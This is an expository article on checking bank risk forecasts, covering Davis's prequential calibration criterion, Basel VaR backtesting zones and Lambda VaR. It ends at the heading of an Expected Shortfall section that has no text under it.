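# Judging risk forecasts when the true loss distribution is unknown

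## Risk forecasts and the problem of checking them

Banks that trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives estimate every day how much those holdings might lose over the next day or the next two weeks. To do this they use a risk measure, a rule that turns all possible losses and their probabilities into one number. Reducing them to one number loses much information, and Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, advise against it where it can be avoided. Often it cannot be avoided, because a capital requirement, an insurance premium or a margin deposit has to be a single number.

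A risk forecast is hard to check because it describes a distribution of losses, but only one loss is then observed. In 2014, Mark Davis, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed a way to judge a long series of risk forecasts while assuming as little as possible about the process that generates the losses.

### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

Suppose that tomorrow's loss on a small portfolio, in millions of pounds, has this distribution:

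| Loss | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 30% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Probability of a loss no larger than this | 60% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

The 95% Value at Risk (VaR) is the smallest figure that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 95%. In this example it is 3, and the loss exceeds it with probability 5%. Expected Shortfall (ES), also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in that worst 5%. The loss is 4 with probability 3% and 10 with probability 2%, so the 95% ES is (3 × 4 + 2 × 10) / 5 = 6.4. ES also equals VaR plus the average amount by which the loss exceeds it in the worst 5%, which is 3 + (3 × 1 + 2 × 7) / 5 = 6.4.

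If the worst outcome were 40 instead of 10, VaR would still be 3, but ES would rise to 18.4. One of the two standard criticisms of VaR is that it does not reflect the size of extreme losses. The other is that the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts, as if diversification had added risk.

When the loss distribution is discrete, the probability of a loss exceeding VaR can be lower than the VaR level implies. In the table, the 97% VaR is 4, but the loss exceeds 4 with probability 2%, not 3%. This mismatch disappears when the distribution is continuous, as most of the theory of checking VaR forecasts assumes.

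A loss distribution can hold for only one day, because by the next evening traders have changed their positions and the market has become calmer or rougher. Each evening, a forecaster therefore needs the conditional distribution, which is the distribution of the next loss given everything known so far, usually written $F_k$ for day $k$. The data-generating process is the unknown mechanism, possibly changing over time, that produces the losses. A model is the forecaster's substitute for this process. It gives a complete set of probabilities for the whole sequence of losses and any other data, from which one can compute a conditional distribution for each day. Even a model that never changes gives a different $F_k$ every day, because the information going into it is different.

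An exceedance is a day on which the loss is larger than the VaR forecast, and a backtest compares past forecasts with the losses that followed. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank capital, requires a bank to compare its one-day 99% VaR with its results over the past 250 trading days. The bank counts exceedances twice, first using the actual loss and then using the loss it would have made if it had held the previous evening's positions without trading. The larger count determines the model's zone. Up to four exceedances put the model in a green zone. Five to nine put it in an amber zone, where the capital requirement rises. At ten or more, the supervisor raises the requirement further or may withdraw permission to use the model.

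An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceedances in 250 days, but the count varies by chance. The Basel Committee calculates that, if the days are independent of one another, such a model produces exactly five exceedances in 6.7% of samples, which puts it in the amber zone.

### Why one day's forecast cannot be refuted

Counting exceedances over a year helps us judge a bank's risk forecasts for that year as a whole. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, argues that we cannot judge the distribution the bank announced for a given day.

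Davis borrows a test from the philosopher Karl Popper, on which a statement is meaningful only if evidence could in principle show it to be false. He applies it to the kind of claim every risk model implies, that given the data up to now, the next return on the FTSE 100 share index has distribution $F$. Only one return is then observed, and it contradicts $F$ outright only if $F$ had made that return impossible. The distributions used in practice allow any value. Waiting for more data does not help, because the following return comes from another conditional distribution, and nobody can rerun the same day to get a second draw. Davis adds that later evidence would be irrelevant anyway, because the bank made its decisions using the figure it had at the time. The claim is therefore meaningless by Popper's standard, and any trust in $F$ rests on modelling assumptions that nobody can check.

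Whether a forecast can be checked depends on the kind of data. A claim about a Geiger counter's count rate can be refuted because physics keeps the decay rate steady. Counts from successive hours come from the same distribution, so a wrong rate shows up in a long enough series. No physical law governs car insurance claims, but they are numerous and largely independent, and the factors that drive them change slowly. Neither justification applies to share prices. Davis plots thirty years of weekly FTSE 100 returns, which show quiet periods interrupted by bursts of large movements, with no sign of a single stable distribution.

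"Meaningless" is probably stronger than the argument needs. A loss with a probability of one in a billion under $F$ would persuade most people that $F$ was wrong, even though $F$ did not strictly exclude it. But a single outcome normally provides little evidence. Suppose a VaR forecast has a claimed exceedance probability of 5% and the true probability is 10%. Nine days in ten pass without an exceedance, and one such day barely helps to distinguish the two figures, because it has probability 90% under the true figure and 95% under the claimed one.

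McNeil (2015), in *Backtesting Trading Book Models Using VaR, Expected Shortfall and Realized p-Values*, accepts most of this. He describes each day's comparison as a "one-off, unrepeatable experiment" and cites Davis on falsifiability. He still keeps the idea of a true distribution for every day, because evidence about a tendency can build up. If a bank habitually sets VaR too low, this will become apparent over time, even if it can't be established from any single day. Davis's position is closer to McNeil's than it sounds, since he also relies on the record instead of the single day. He proposes to ask whether "our objective in building the model has been achieved" and to drop the question of whether the model is correct.

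### Capital cushions and daily monitoring

Kou and colleagues sort risk measures by purpose. Internal measures serve an institution's own managers and shareholders, while regulators impose external measures on every institution for the safety of the financial system. Kou and colleagues liken the two to morality and law. Davis uses the same terms to make his own point about evidence, which is that some risk figures accumulate a useful record and others do not.

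Davis compares setting regulatory capital to designing a flood barrier. Engineers combine physical models, the statistics of extremes and a thin historical record to estimate how often the sea will pass a given height. Somebody then weighs the protection against the cost, and everyone hopes that the flood that would test the barrier never comes. Capital calculations are similar. They use VaR or ES at levels such as 99.5% or 99.75%, and their input data may come from stressed periods of the past. Counting failures is almost useless for checking forecasts at those levels because failures are so rare. An accurate 99.5% VaR fails on average once in 200 separate ten-day periods, or about once in eight years of trading, and a 99.75% VaR about once in sixteen years. Davis thinks the important technical question for such figures is whether they are numerically stable, so that small differences between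 two banks' models do not lead to very different capital charges.

Daily monitoring of a trading desk is more like short-range weather forecasting, because the level is lower, say 95%, and the outcome is known the next day. In a year of 250 days, an accurate forecaster has twelve or thirteen exceedances on average, while one whose true exceedance rate is 10% has about twenty-five. A year is long enough to detect a difference of that size, which is why Davis limits his criterion to internal measures.

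The distinction between the two is less clear in the actual rules, which regulators were still revising in late 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases the requirement on 97.5% ES over a ten-day base horizon, which banks must calibrate to a period of stress. This ES estimates what today's portfolio would lose if such stress returned, so the result of an ordinary two weeks can hardly confirm or refute it. The backtest instead uses one-day 99% VaR. A bank that passes has some support for the modelling behind both figures, but only indirect support for the capital figure itself.

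### The weather forecaster's answer

Meteorologists faced the same problem much earlier. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, neither rain nor a dry day refutes the forecast, and the next day's weather is a new case. Meteorologists therefore collect all the days on which the forecaster said 30% and check how often it rained.

Davis (2015), in *Prequential Elicitability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small example. Each evening for fourteen days a forecaster states the probability of rain on the next day in steps of one tenth, and a day counts as wet if at least half a millimetre falls. Sorting the days by forecast gives a calibration table:

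| Forecast probability | Days with this forecast | Wet days among them | Relative frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4, 10 | none | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3, 6, 13 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 1, 7, 12 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 8, 14 | 8, 14 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2, 5, 9, 11 | 5, 9, 11 | 0.75 |

For a good forecaster, the first and last columns should agree in the long run, but fourteen days are far too few to tell whether they do. The row for 0.5 looks worst because it rained both times, but that would happen to a perfect forecaster one time in four.

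A plot of the last column against the first is a reliability diagram, and good forecasts lie near its diagonal. Davis reproduces one, which he credits to the statistician Philip Dawid, for 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that a single forecaster in Chicago made between 1972 and 1976. Each probability value has around 200 forecasts, so the standard error of a frequency near one half is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 35 points for two cases. Closeness to the diagonal is therefore informative here, and Davis considers it beyond doubt that this forecaster was doing a good job. The diagram still does not show whether the forecast for any particular afternoon was correct.

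The table groups outcomes by the forecast issued. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* distinguishes this kind of calibration from a cruder one, which only requires the average of all forecasts to match the overall frequency of the event. It rained on seven of the fourteen days. Suppose another forecaster had announced 0.9 before each of the seven dry days and 0.1 before each of the seven wet ones. His average forecast would be 0.5, the same as the frequency of rain, so he would pass the cruder check. The grouped table would show that he was badly calibrated, because it rained on none of the days when he forecast 0.9 and on all of the days when he forecast 0.1.

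Unlike a rain forecaster, who gives a changing probability for the same event each day, a VaR forecaster works with a fixed probability, say 5%, and chooses the event by naming the threshold that the loss should exceed with that probability. Every VaR forecast at a given level therefore falls into one row of the calibration table. Sorting by stated probability, the check that exposed the perverse rain forecaster, now gives only an overall count of exceedances. Restoring the check would require sorting the days in some other way, such as into those with a high VaR forecast and those with a low one.

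### The prequential principles

The calibration table uses only the forecasts and the observed weather. Dawid generalized this restriction into an approach to statistics that he called "prequential", a blend of "predictive" (or "probabilistic") and "sequential". At each step, a forecaster uses the data so far to forecast the next item, then sees that item. At the end, someone compares the full sequence of forecasts with the outcomes, judging the forecasts either on their own or against a rival's. Comparisons with a rival usually use scoring functions, which give each forecast a penalty that depends on the forecast and its outcome.

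Under the weak prequential principle, an assessment may depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. It may not depend on how the forecaster arrived at the numbers or on what she would have forecast had events gone differently. An evaluator can therefore judge a forecaster who has no explicit method, or a bank that replaced its model halfway through the year.

A criterion that seems reasonable can break the rule. Dawid and Vovk (1999) give an example in *Prequential probability* that amounts to the following. A coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so before the first toss, the probability of heads on every toss is one half. A forecaster who knows this watches the tosses and updates her forecasts. If the coin's probability of heads is 0.8, heads come up about 80% of the time and her forecasts approach 0.8. But if an assessor compares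 the frequency of heads with the probabilities that held before the first toss, she fails, although she made no mistake. The assessor has used numbers that the forecaster never issued and that nobody could reconstruct from her record.

Bank supervisors also use evidence beyond the forecasting record. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a trading desk must also pass a test that compares the profits and losses computed by its risk model with those from revaluing the same positions for the desk's official accounts. Supervisors thereby check how the model works, which seems sensible. They can do this and still follow the weak principle, which concerns only what one may conclude from a forecasting record.

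Even when a criterion uses only permitted inputs, someone has to decide when its value is large enough to cast doubt on the forecasts. That normally takes a probability calculation, which needs a distribution for the data. The strong prequential principle deals with this step. Dawid and Vovk state it in terms of two parties, Forecaster and Nature, where Nature is whatever produces the outcomes. Suppose Forecaster is right, so that forecasts and outcomes both follow one probability law $P$. The strong principle requires the criterion's probabilistic behaviour to be the same, at least in the long run, whatever $P$ is. Davis's version requires this only for laws within a stated class.

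Dawid and Vovk illustrate what the principle rules out with two forecasters and a series in which every observed value is 4. The first forecaster believes that each value follows a normal distribution with mean equal to half the previous value and variance 1. The second believes that the values are independent and normal with mean 2 and variance 1. Because half of 4 is 2, they issue identical forecasts from the second value onwards, and they also give the first value the same distribution. Suppose an assessor uses each model to calculate the probability, before any values are observed, that the hundredth value will be 4 or more. The first model gives that value mean 0 and variance 4/3, so the probability is 0.00027. The second gives it mean 2 and variance 1, so the probability is 0.023. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 85, even though both forecasters issued the same forecasts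 for the same outcomes.

The choice of statistic causes the problem. If the assessor had used the sum of all $n$ values, it would have been about $2\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above its expected value under both models, and for large $n$ the two verdicts would agree. In banking, the strong principle rules out a backtest whose pass mark is correct only if losses follow one particular volatility model.

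Forecasts of trading losses use past losses and other information, such as interest rates, exchange rates and option prices. Dawid and Vovk allow for this in their "super-strong" principle, which requires the criterion to behave the same way even if Nature and Forecaster both see additional information. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) applies that principle to a method of testing forecasts by betting. The method must agree with ordinary probability theory whatever distribution is assumed to generate the data.

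### Fair bets and martingales

Betting also explains how a criterion could behave the same way under every probability law. Each rain forecast can serve as a price. When the forecast is 0.4, the forecaster sells a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if it rains. A gambler who bought one ticket a day through the fortnight in the table would have paid £5.90 and collected £7, a gain of £1.10. If every forecast was right, each ticket was worth its price on average, so the expected daily change in her money, given all that had happened before, was zero. A running total with this property is a martingale. The daily bets need not be identical or independent. Her gain is only weak evidence against the forecaster, because the standard deviation of her total under correct forecasts is about £1.77.

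For 95% VaR, the ticket costs 5p each day and pays £1 if an exceedance occurs. As long as each VaR is the right quantile of its own day's loss distribution, 5p is always a fair price and the gambler's total is a martingale, even if tomorrow's distribution looks nothing like today's. Results from days with different distributions can therefore be added together, which makes the falsifiability argument much weaker when a whole record is being judged. Davis's calibration criterion, which he originally called "consistency", is a condition on a running total of this kind.

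Even if the expected change is zero, the total can move far from zero, and how far depends on the size of the bets. The holder of an exceedance ticket wins at most 95p and loses at most 5p in a day. Dawid and Vovk similarly consider only outcomes that are yes-or-no or lie between fixed bounds. But trading losses have no obvious upper bound, and a check on Expected Shortfall has to account for their size.

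## The calibration criterion and why it works for Value at Risk

Suppose that every evening a forecaster sells a 5p ticket that pays £1 if the loss exceeds her 95% VaR. She gains 5p on most days and loses 95p on the others. Under Davis's criterion, if every forecast is right, the running total of daily results like these must stay small relative to the number of days recorded, whichever process in a stated class generates the losses.

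### Identification functions

The seller's daily result is an example of an identification function. This is a function $V(x,y)$ of the forecast $x$ and the outcome $y$ whose expected value is zero exactly when $x$ is the right figure for the distribution of $y$. For VaR at level $\beta$ it is

$$V(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\} - \beta,$$

where the first term is 1 if the loss is no larger than the forecast and 0 otherwise. The expected value is the probability of such a loss minus $\beta$. If a 95% forecast really has an exceedance probability of 10%, this comes to 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, and the seller loses 5p a day on average. If the forecast is too high, she makes an average profit. For a forecast of the mean loss, the identification function is just the forecast error, $x - y$.

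"Exactly when" sets two requirements. A right forecast must give an expected value of zero, which is why we can add up results from days with different distributions. A wrong forecast must give a nonzero expected value, because otherwise the total could not reveal the error. A function that always equals zero is useless because it meets only the first requirement. The VaR function meets both if the loss distribution is continuous and has no gaps. It fails the second in the small discrete example used earlier, where losses of 3 and 4 were possible but nothing in between, because every forecast from 3 up to just below 4 gives an expected value of zero at the 95% level.

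### Davis's definition

Davis calls a risk measure $\mathfrak{s}$ calibrated in a class of processes if, for every process $\mathbb{P}^m$ in the class,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{b_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(Y_k,\, \mathfrak{s}(F_k^m)\big) = 0 \quad \text{with probability one under } \mathbb{P}^m.$$

The class contains the candidate processes for the losses $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ and any other data the forecaster watches. In one process the losses may be independent, in another a bad week may make the next week riskier, and in a third the behaviour of the data may change on a future date. $F_k^m$ is the conditional distribution of the loss on day $k$ under process $m$, so $\mathfrak{s}(F_k^m)$ is the forecast that someone who knew the process would issue.

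The calibration function $\ell$ turns each pair of loss and forecast into an error. When the forecast is right, the expected error given everything known the evening before must be zero under every process in the class. Davis treats $\ell$ as an identification function under another name, although his formal condition contains only the first of the two requirements above. The difference rarely matters for VaR, but it does for a generalisation of VaR discussed at the end of this section.

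We divide the total by the norming sequence $b_n$, which must increase without limit. Each term must be known the evening before it applies. The usual choice is $b_n = n$, which gives the average error.

So far the definition describes a risk measure and not a forecaster. To judge a forecaster, Davis replaces the ideal forecasts with the figures $\pi(k)$ that she actually issued and calculates

$$J_n = \frac{1}{b_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(Y_k, \pi(k)\big).$$

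Computing $J_n$ requires only the forecaster's forecasts and the losses, so it satisfies the weak prequential principle. If the losses came from any process in the class and her forecasts were right, $J_n$ would tend to zero. A value that stays away from zero is therefore evidence against her forecasts.

How strongly a small $J_n$ supports her forecasts depends on the class of processes and on the norming sequence $b_n$. If the class contained only processes with constant volatility, a forecaster with a large $J_n$ could object that real volatility changes, so nobody had shown that correct forecasts would have done better. Each process added to the class removes an objection like this. The norming sequence determines how large an accumulated error can go unnoticed. Each VaR error is at most 1 in absolute value, so their total after $n$ days is at most $n$ in absolute value, and with $b_n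 = n^2$ any forecasts would give a limit of zero. A sequence that grows more slowly excludes more wrong forecasts. Davis therefore wants the largest class and the slowest-growing sequence for which the limit still holds.

He uses the processes in the class as a standard of comparison, to show how the record would look if the losses did have conditional distributions and the forecaster had used them correctly. He does not assume that the observed losses came from one of these processes, or from any random process at all. If her record looks quite different, she cannot defend it by naming a process in the class under which all her forecasts were right. If it looks similar, she has met a necessary condition, but forecasts almost unrelated to the data might also have met it.

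### Three meanings of "consistent"

Davis (2014) called the same definition "consistency" when he presented *A Prequential Approach to Financial Risk Management* at a workshop in Mexico, but renamed it "calibration" in the version published in 2016. *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (Burzoni, Peri and Ruffo, 2016) kept the old name and noted the change in a footnote, because Davis made it while their paper was under review.

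The new name avoids a clash with two established uses of "consistent", both of which also occur in Davis's paper:

- A scoring function is consistent if its expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster reports the true figure. This concerns one distribution at a time and involves no limit.
- An estimator is consistent if it converges to the quantity it estimates as the data accumulate. Davis proves this for an estimator that he uses to test whether exceedances cluster.

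In the original terminology for calibration, "consistent" described the risk measure, and the limit concerned the errors of correct forecasts. The abstract of Davis's later version still mentions a "consistency test".

### Putting each loss on its own day's scale

A loss of £3 million may be unremarkable on one day and almost unheard of on another. Suppose losses are normal with mean zero, and that their standard deviation is £1 million in calm markets and £3 million in rough ones. The probability of a loss no larger than £3 million is then 99.87% on a calm day and 84% on a rough one. A classical result, generally credited to the statistician Murray Rosenblatt in 1952, concerns what happens when we replace every loss by this probability,

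$$U_k = F_k(Y_k).$$

Davis proves a slight extension of it, which leads to the VaR result in three steps.

**Each $U_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1.** For $U_k$ to be at most 0.3, the loss must be no larger than the 30% quantile of its own distribution. If that distribution is continuous, this happens with probability exactly 0.3. The same argument works for every other number between 0 and 1.

**The $U_k$ are independent.** $F_k$ is the distribution of the loss given everything known the evening before. After a quiet month or after a crash, the probability that $U_k$ is at most 0.3 is therefore still 0.3. Since nothing in the past alters the odds for $U_k$, it is independent of the earlier values. Repeating the argument day by day gives

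$$\mathbb{P}(U_1 \le u_1, \dots, U_n \le u_n) = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n.$$

The losses can depend on one another to any degree, because $F_k$ already accounts for that dependence. The forecaster's information must include the past losses and can include anything else.

**An exceedance depends only on $U_k$.** Leaving aside events of probability zero, the loss is above its 95% VaR exactly when $U_k$ is above 0.95. If the forecasts are right, each loss therefore exceeds its VaR with probability 5%, independently of the others.

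The only condition is that each day's conditional distribution is continuous. The result holds for VaR even if volatility clusters, the tails are so heavy that the mean loss is infinite, and the process never stabilizes, because an exceedance is a yes-or-no event with a fixed probability. By contrast, the size of a loss beyond VaR still depends on the shape of $F_k$ after the change of scale. Davis needs further conditions for means, and so for Expected Shortfall.

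### From coin tosses to Theorem 5.2

The seller's total after $n$ days, $S_n$, is the sum of the terms $\mathbf{1}\{Y_k \le q_k\} - \beta$, where $q_k$ is the correct VaR for day $k$. The strong law of large numbers implies that $S_n/n$ tends to zero with probability one. VaR is therefore calibrated with $b_n = n$ for all processes with continuous conditional distributions.

The law of the iterated logarithm gives a much sharper result. It identifies the boundary

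$$\sigma\sqrt{2n\log\log n}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)},$$

as the one that separates what the total does from what it does not do. The total returns again and again to values close to the boundary, on both sides of zero, but it crosses a boundary even 1% wider only finitely many times. For 95% VaR, $\sigma$ is about 0.218. After 1,000 days the boundary corresponds to about 14 exceedances too many or too few, which is 1.4 percentage points of the exceedance rate. After a million days it corresponds to about 500, or 0.05 percentage points.

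Theorem 5.2 of Davis's paper follows at once. For any sequence $b_n$ that increases to infinity, however slowly,

$$\frac{S_n}{b_n\sqrt{n\log\log n}} \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

The factor $b_n$ is necessary because without it, the ratio for 95% VaR would swing forever between about −0.31 and 0.31. A norming sequence that grows no faster than $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$ does not work, but there is no slowest one that does, because we could replace any $b_n$ by its square root, which grows more slowly but still increases to infinity.

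The sharper result can detect errors that the simple average misses. Suppose a forecaster's 95% VaR is always too low, but the error shrinks over time. On day $k$ the true exceedance probability is 5% plus $5\% \times k^{-1/4}$, so it starts at 10% and falls to 5.5% by day 10,000. By then she has had, on average, about 67 more exceedances than she should, and the excess keeps growing in proportion to $n^{3/4}$. The excess divided by $n$ still tends to zero, so she passes the test based on the simple average even though every forecast was wrong. She fails if the excess is divided by $n^{0.6}$ instead, because that ratio grows without limit. Theorem 5.2 allows dividing by $n^{0.6}$ because it grows faster than $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$, and Davis used this scaling in his 2014 talk to plot a record of forecasts for the FTSE 100.

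However, a limit cannot be used to judge an actual bank because, as Davis points out, no initial stretch of data affects it. A bank could have an exceedance every day for ten years and still satisfy the theorem if its later record were good enough.

### A test for 250 days

A usable test comes from the step before the limit, because the coin-toss result holds exactly for a record of any length. If all $n$ forecasts are right, the number of exceedances $N$ has a binomial distribution:

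$$\mathbb{P}(N=j) = \binom{n}{j}(1-\beta)^{j}\beta^{\,n-j}.$$

If a 99% VaR model is accurate, the probability of no exceedances in 250 days is $0.99^{250}$, or 8.1%. The probabilities of one, two, three and four are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five probabilities sum to 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more exceedances in 10.8% of years. This calculation uses no volatility model, and in this respect the test meets the strong prequential principle for every sample size.

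The zones of the Basel backtest come from the same distribution. In the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceedances for which an accurate model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. The probability of four or fewer is 89.22% and the probability of five or fewer is 95.88%, so amber starts at five. The red zone uses 99.99% instead of 95% and starts at ten. Because five itself counts as amber, an accurate model raises a false alarm 10.8% of the time, not the 5% that the rule might suggest.

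The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. Its binomial tables give these probabilities for one year, where "coverage" means the true probability that the loss stays within the bank's reported 99% VaR:

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
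| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with 98% coverage has twice as many exceedances as it should, but stays in the green zone 44% of the time and out of the red zone 97% of the time. If losses are normal, its VaR is about 12% too low. With heavier tails the gap is larger, but the probabilities in the table stay the same because they depend only on the exceedance rate.

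The Committee multiplies the modelled capital figure by 1.50 in the green zone and 2.00 in the red zone. In the amber zone, the multiplier rises with the number of exceedances, from 1.70 after five to 1.92 after nine. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for normal losses the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times the 98% quantile, so the first increase raises the multiplier by that ratio, from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee acknowledges that heavy tails would call for a larger increase.

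More data would help. The Committee advises recalculating the boundaries for other sample sizes, and for 1,000 days the amber zone would start at 15 exceedances. A model with 98% coverage would then stay green only about 10% of the time, while an accurate one would leave the green zone about 8% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank may well have replaced the model, which makes the result less useful to a supervisor who has to decide about the current one.

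The actual Basel count also differs from the binomial one, because it is the larger of two counts, one based on actual losses and one based on the losses that unchanged positions would have made. The larger count reaches five at least as often as either alone, so the false alarm rate can be higher than 10.8%. The Basel Committee sets much looser limits for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceedances of its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% VaR. An accurate model would average 2.5 and about 6, respectively. Under the binomial distribution, a desk whose reported 99% VaR is really a 95% VaR stays within the first limit 52% of the time.

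The coin-toss result implies that exceedances should be independent as well as occur at the right rate, but counting them tests only the rate. Ten exceedances spread over a year and ten in a single fortnight give the same count. Davis therefore adds a test that lets the chance of an exceedance depend on whether one happened the day before, while keeping the overall rate correct. He estimates the probability that an exceedance is followed by a day without one, which is 0.95 if exceedances of a 95% VaR are independent. With 250 days of data, the test can detect strong clustering but not moderate clustering. At the 5% significance level, it rejects independence only if the estimate is below 0.76, meaning that more than 24% of exceedances are followed by another the next day. With 1,000 days, the threshold rises to 0.88.

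### The Basel rule in 2026

The version of the Basel Committee's backtesting chapter current at the end of August 2026 dates from January 2023 and contains the zones and multipliers given above. Each jurisdiction has to put the chapter into its own law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes their progress as of June 2026. Canada and Japan had adopted the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the wider set of market risk rules that includes the chapter. The EU will apply the FRTB from 1 January 2027. The Commission expected the United Kingdom to allow internal models under the FRTB from 2028. The United States had published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date.

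The Commission also adopted temporary relief for EU banks. Until the end of 2029, a desk will not face higher capital requirements for failing the test that compares its risk model's profits and losses with those from its official valuations. The Commission's summary of the relief does not mention any change to the exceedance count. Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, that the Commission also plans permanent changes, so further revision is likely. In November, Wilkes reported that risk managers expected the reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly. The three-zone rule therefore seems likely to survive in some form, but it may apply to relatively few trading desks.

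### Where the coin-toss result stops

Davis considers the continuity condition harmless for risk management because no sensible model gives a specific future price a positive probability. But a portfolio's loss distribution can have a discrete part even if the price distribution does not. Someone who buys an option that expires tomorrow loses exactly the premium if it expires worthless, which may be the most likely outcome. Davis himself notes, when discussing means, that option-like payoffs can put positive probability on a single value.

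If the discrete distribution used earlier applied every day, a forecaster who always reported its 97% VaR of 4 would be right. Yet over 10,000 days she would have about 200 exceedances instead of 300, and her average error would never approach zero. Correct VaR forecasts can produce too few exceedances on average but not too many, because the probability of a loss above the true VaR is never higher than the stated level. A test that rejects only for too many exceedances therefore stays valid but becomes more conservative, while one that also rejects for too few can reject a perfect forecaster.

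Simulation creates a milder version of the problem. A VaR model that draws on a finite number of scenarios has a discrete distribution, which Davis says in a footnote would need some smoothing. With 250 equally likely scenarios, the 99% VaR is the third-largest loss, and the model's own probability of a larger loss is 0.8% instead of 1%. With 10,000 scenarios, the mismatch is always smaller than 0.01 percentage points, too small for any realistic backtest to detect.

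Overlapping horizons cause a different problem. Suppose that every day a bank forecasts its loss over the next ten days. When it issues Tuesday's forecast, it does not yet know the result of Monday's, and the two ten-day periods have nine days in common. Each $U_k$ is still uniform, but the second step of the proof fails, because one large daily loss can produce exceedances in ten successive forecasts.

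The long-run result still holds. We can split the forecasts into ten series, the first made on days 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second on days 2, 12, 22 and so on. Within each series, one period ends before the next forecast, so Rosenblatt's argument applies and the series satisfies Theorem 5.2. The ten totals are each small compared with the norming sequence, so their sum is too. The binomial test is no longer valid, because the spread of the overall count now depends on how strongly the ten series move together, which depends on the unknown process. If they moved perfectly together, the standard deviation of the count would be about 3.2 times the binomial figure. A bank could avoid the problem by using only one of the ten series, but this would leave 25 forecasts a year, with one exceedance of a 99% VaR every four years on average.

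The Basel Committee backtests one-day VaR because large trading banks change their positions so much over several days that the resulting profit or loss is weak evidence about the portfolio whose risk they measured.

### Lambda VaR

VaR does well because an exceedance has a known probability, so the same proof might work for other measures built on exceedances, such as Lambda VaR, which Frittelli, Maggis and Peri introduced in 2014. It replaces VaR's fixed probability with a tolerance $\lambda(x)$ that can vary with the size of the loss. Lambda VaR is the highest figure such that, for every loss size up to it, the probability of a loss at least that large is above the tolerance. Burzoni and colleagues write losses as negative numbers, but their results are restated here with losses as positive numbers.

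Suppose a bank tolerates a 5% probability for losses up to £10 million but only 1% for anything larger. Two portfolios have the same 95% VaR, £5 million, but different Lambda VaRs. In the first, the probability of losing more than £10 million is 0.2%, which is within the tolerance, so its Lambda VaR is also £5 million. In the second, that probability is 2%, and the probability of losing more than £20 million is 1%, so its Lambda VaR is £20 million.

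Burzoni and colleagues prove in Theorem 19 that Lambda VaR meets Davis's criterion for every process with continuous conditional distributions. The forecast $x_k$ and its tolerance $\lambda(x_k)$ are both known the evening before. By Rosenblatt's argument, a correct forecast is exceeded with probability exactly $\lambda(x_k)$, which may change from day to day. The daily differences between the exceedance indicator and the tolerance add up to a martingale with steps no larger than 1, and Burzoni and colleagues show that the average difference tends to zero. Lambda VaR lacks some of VaR's advantages, since the number of exceedances is no longer binomial and its distribution can depend on the process.

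The theorem also requires that the tolerance not jump upwards as losses grow, a condition the paper does not state. Suppose the tolerance is 1% for losses up to £10 million and 5% above that, and the probability of losing more than £10 million is 3%. Lambda VaR is then £10 million. The tolerance there is 1% but exceedances occur 3% of the time, so the average error of a perfect forecaster tends to two percentage points instead of zero. Few banks would want such a tolerance, and the theorem holds for a tolerance that falls as losses grow, even if it falls in jumps.

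Burzoni and colleagues also construct a scoring function for Lambda VaR, but prove it works only for distributions whose exceedance probability crosses the tolerance once. The second portfolio above breaks this condition. Its exceedance probability is above the tolerance up to £5 million, below it from £5 million to £10 million, above it from £10 million to £20 million, and below it after that. As the reported figure rises, the expected penalty falls wherever the exceedance probability is above the tolerance and rises wherever it is below. If the exceedance probability changes in a straight line between the points given, the penalty rises by 0.075 between £5 million and £10 million, then falls by only 0.05 between £10 million and £20 million. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore report £5 million, although the Lambda VaR is £20 million.

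Burzoni and colleagues give a similar counterexample. They also construct a tolerance for which two distributions have the same Lambda VaR but an equal mixture of them has a different one. No scoring function can therefore be strictly consistent for Lambda VaR on a class containing all three. A bank can avoid such cases by choosing the tolerance to suit the distributions it considers possible, as Burzoni and colleagues show for a family of normal distributions.

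On this evidence, the calibration criterion seems to cover far more processes than the score does, but part of the difference arises because it is a weaker requirement. For the second portfolio, if a forecaster reports £5 million every day, losses exceed her forecast 5% of the time. This matches the 5% tolerance, so her average error also tends to zero even though her forecast is wrong. Davis's formal condition requires only that right forecasts have an expected error of zero, whereas a true identification function would also give wrong forecasts a nonzero expected error. The calibration function does this when the exceedance probability crosses the tolerance only once, which is true of the same distributions for which the score works.

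## Expected Shortfall and the unseen tail

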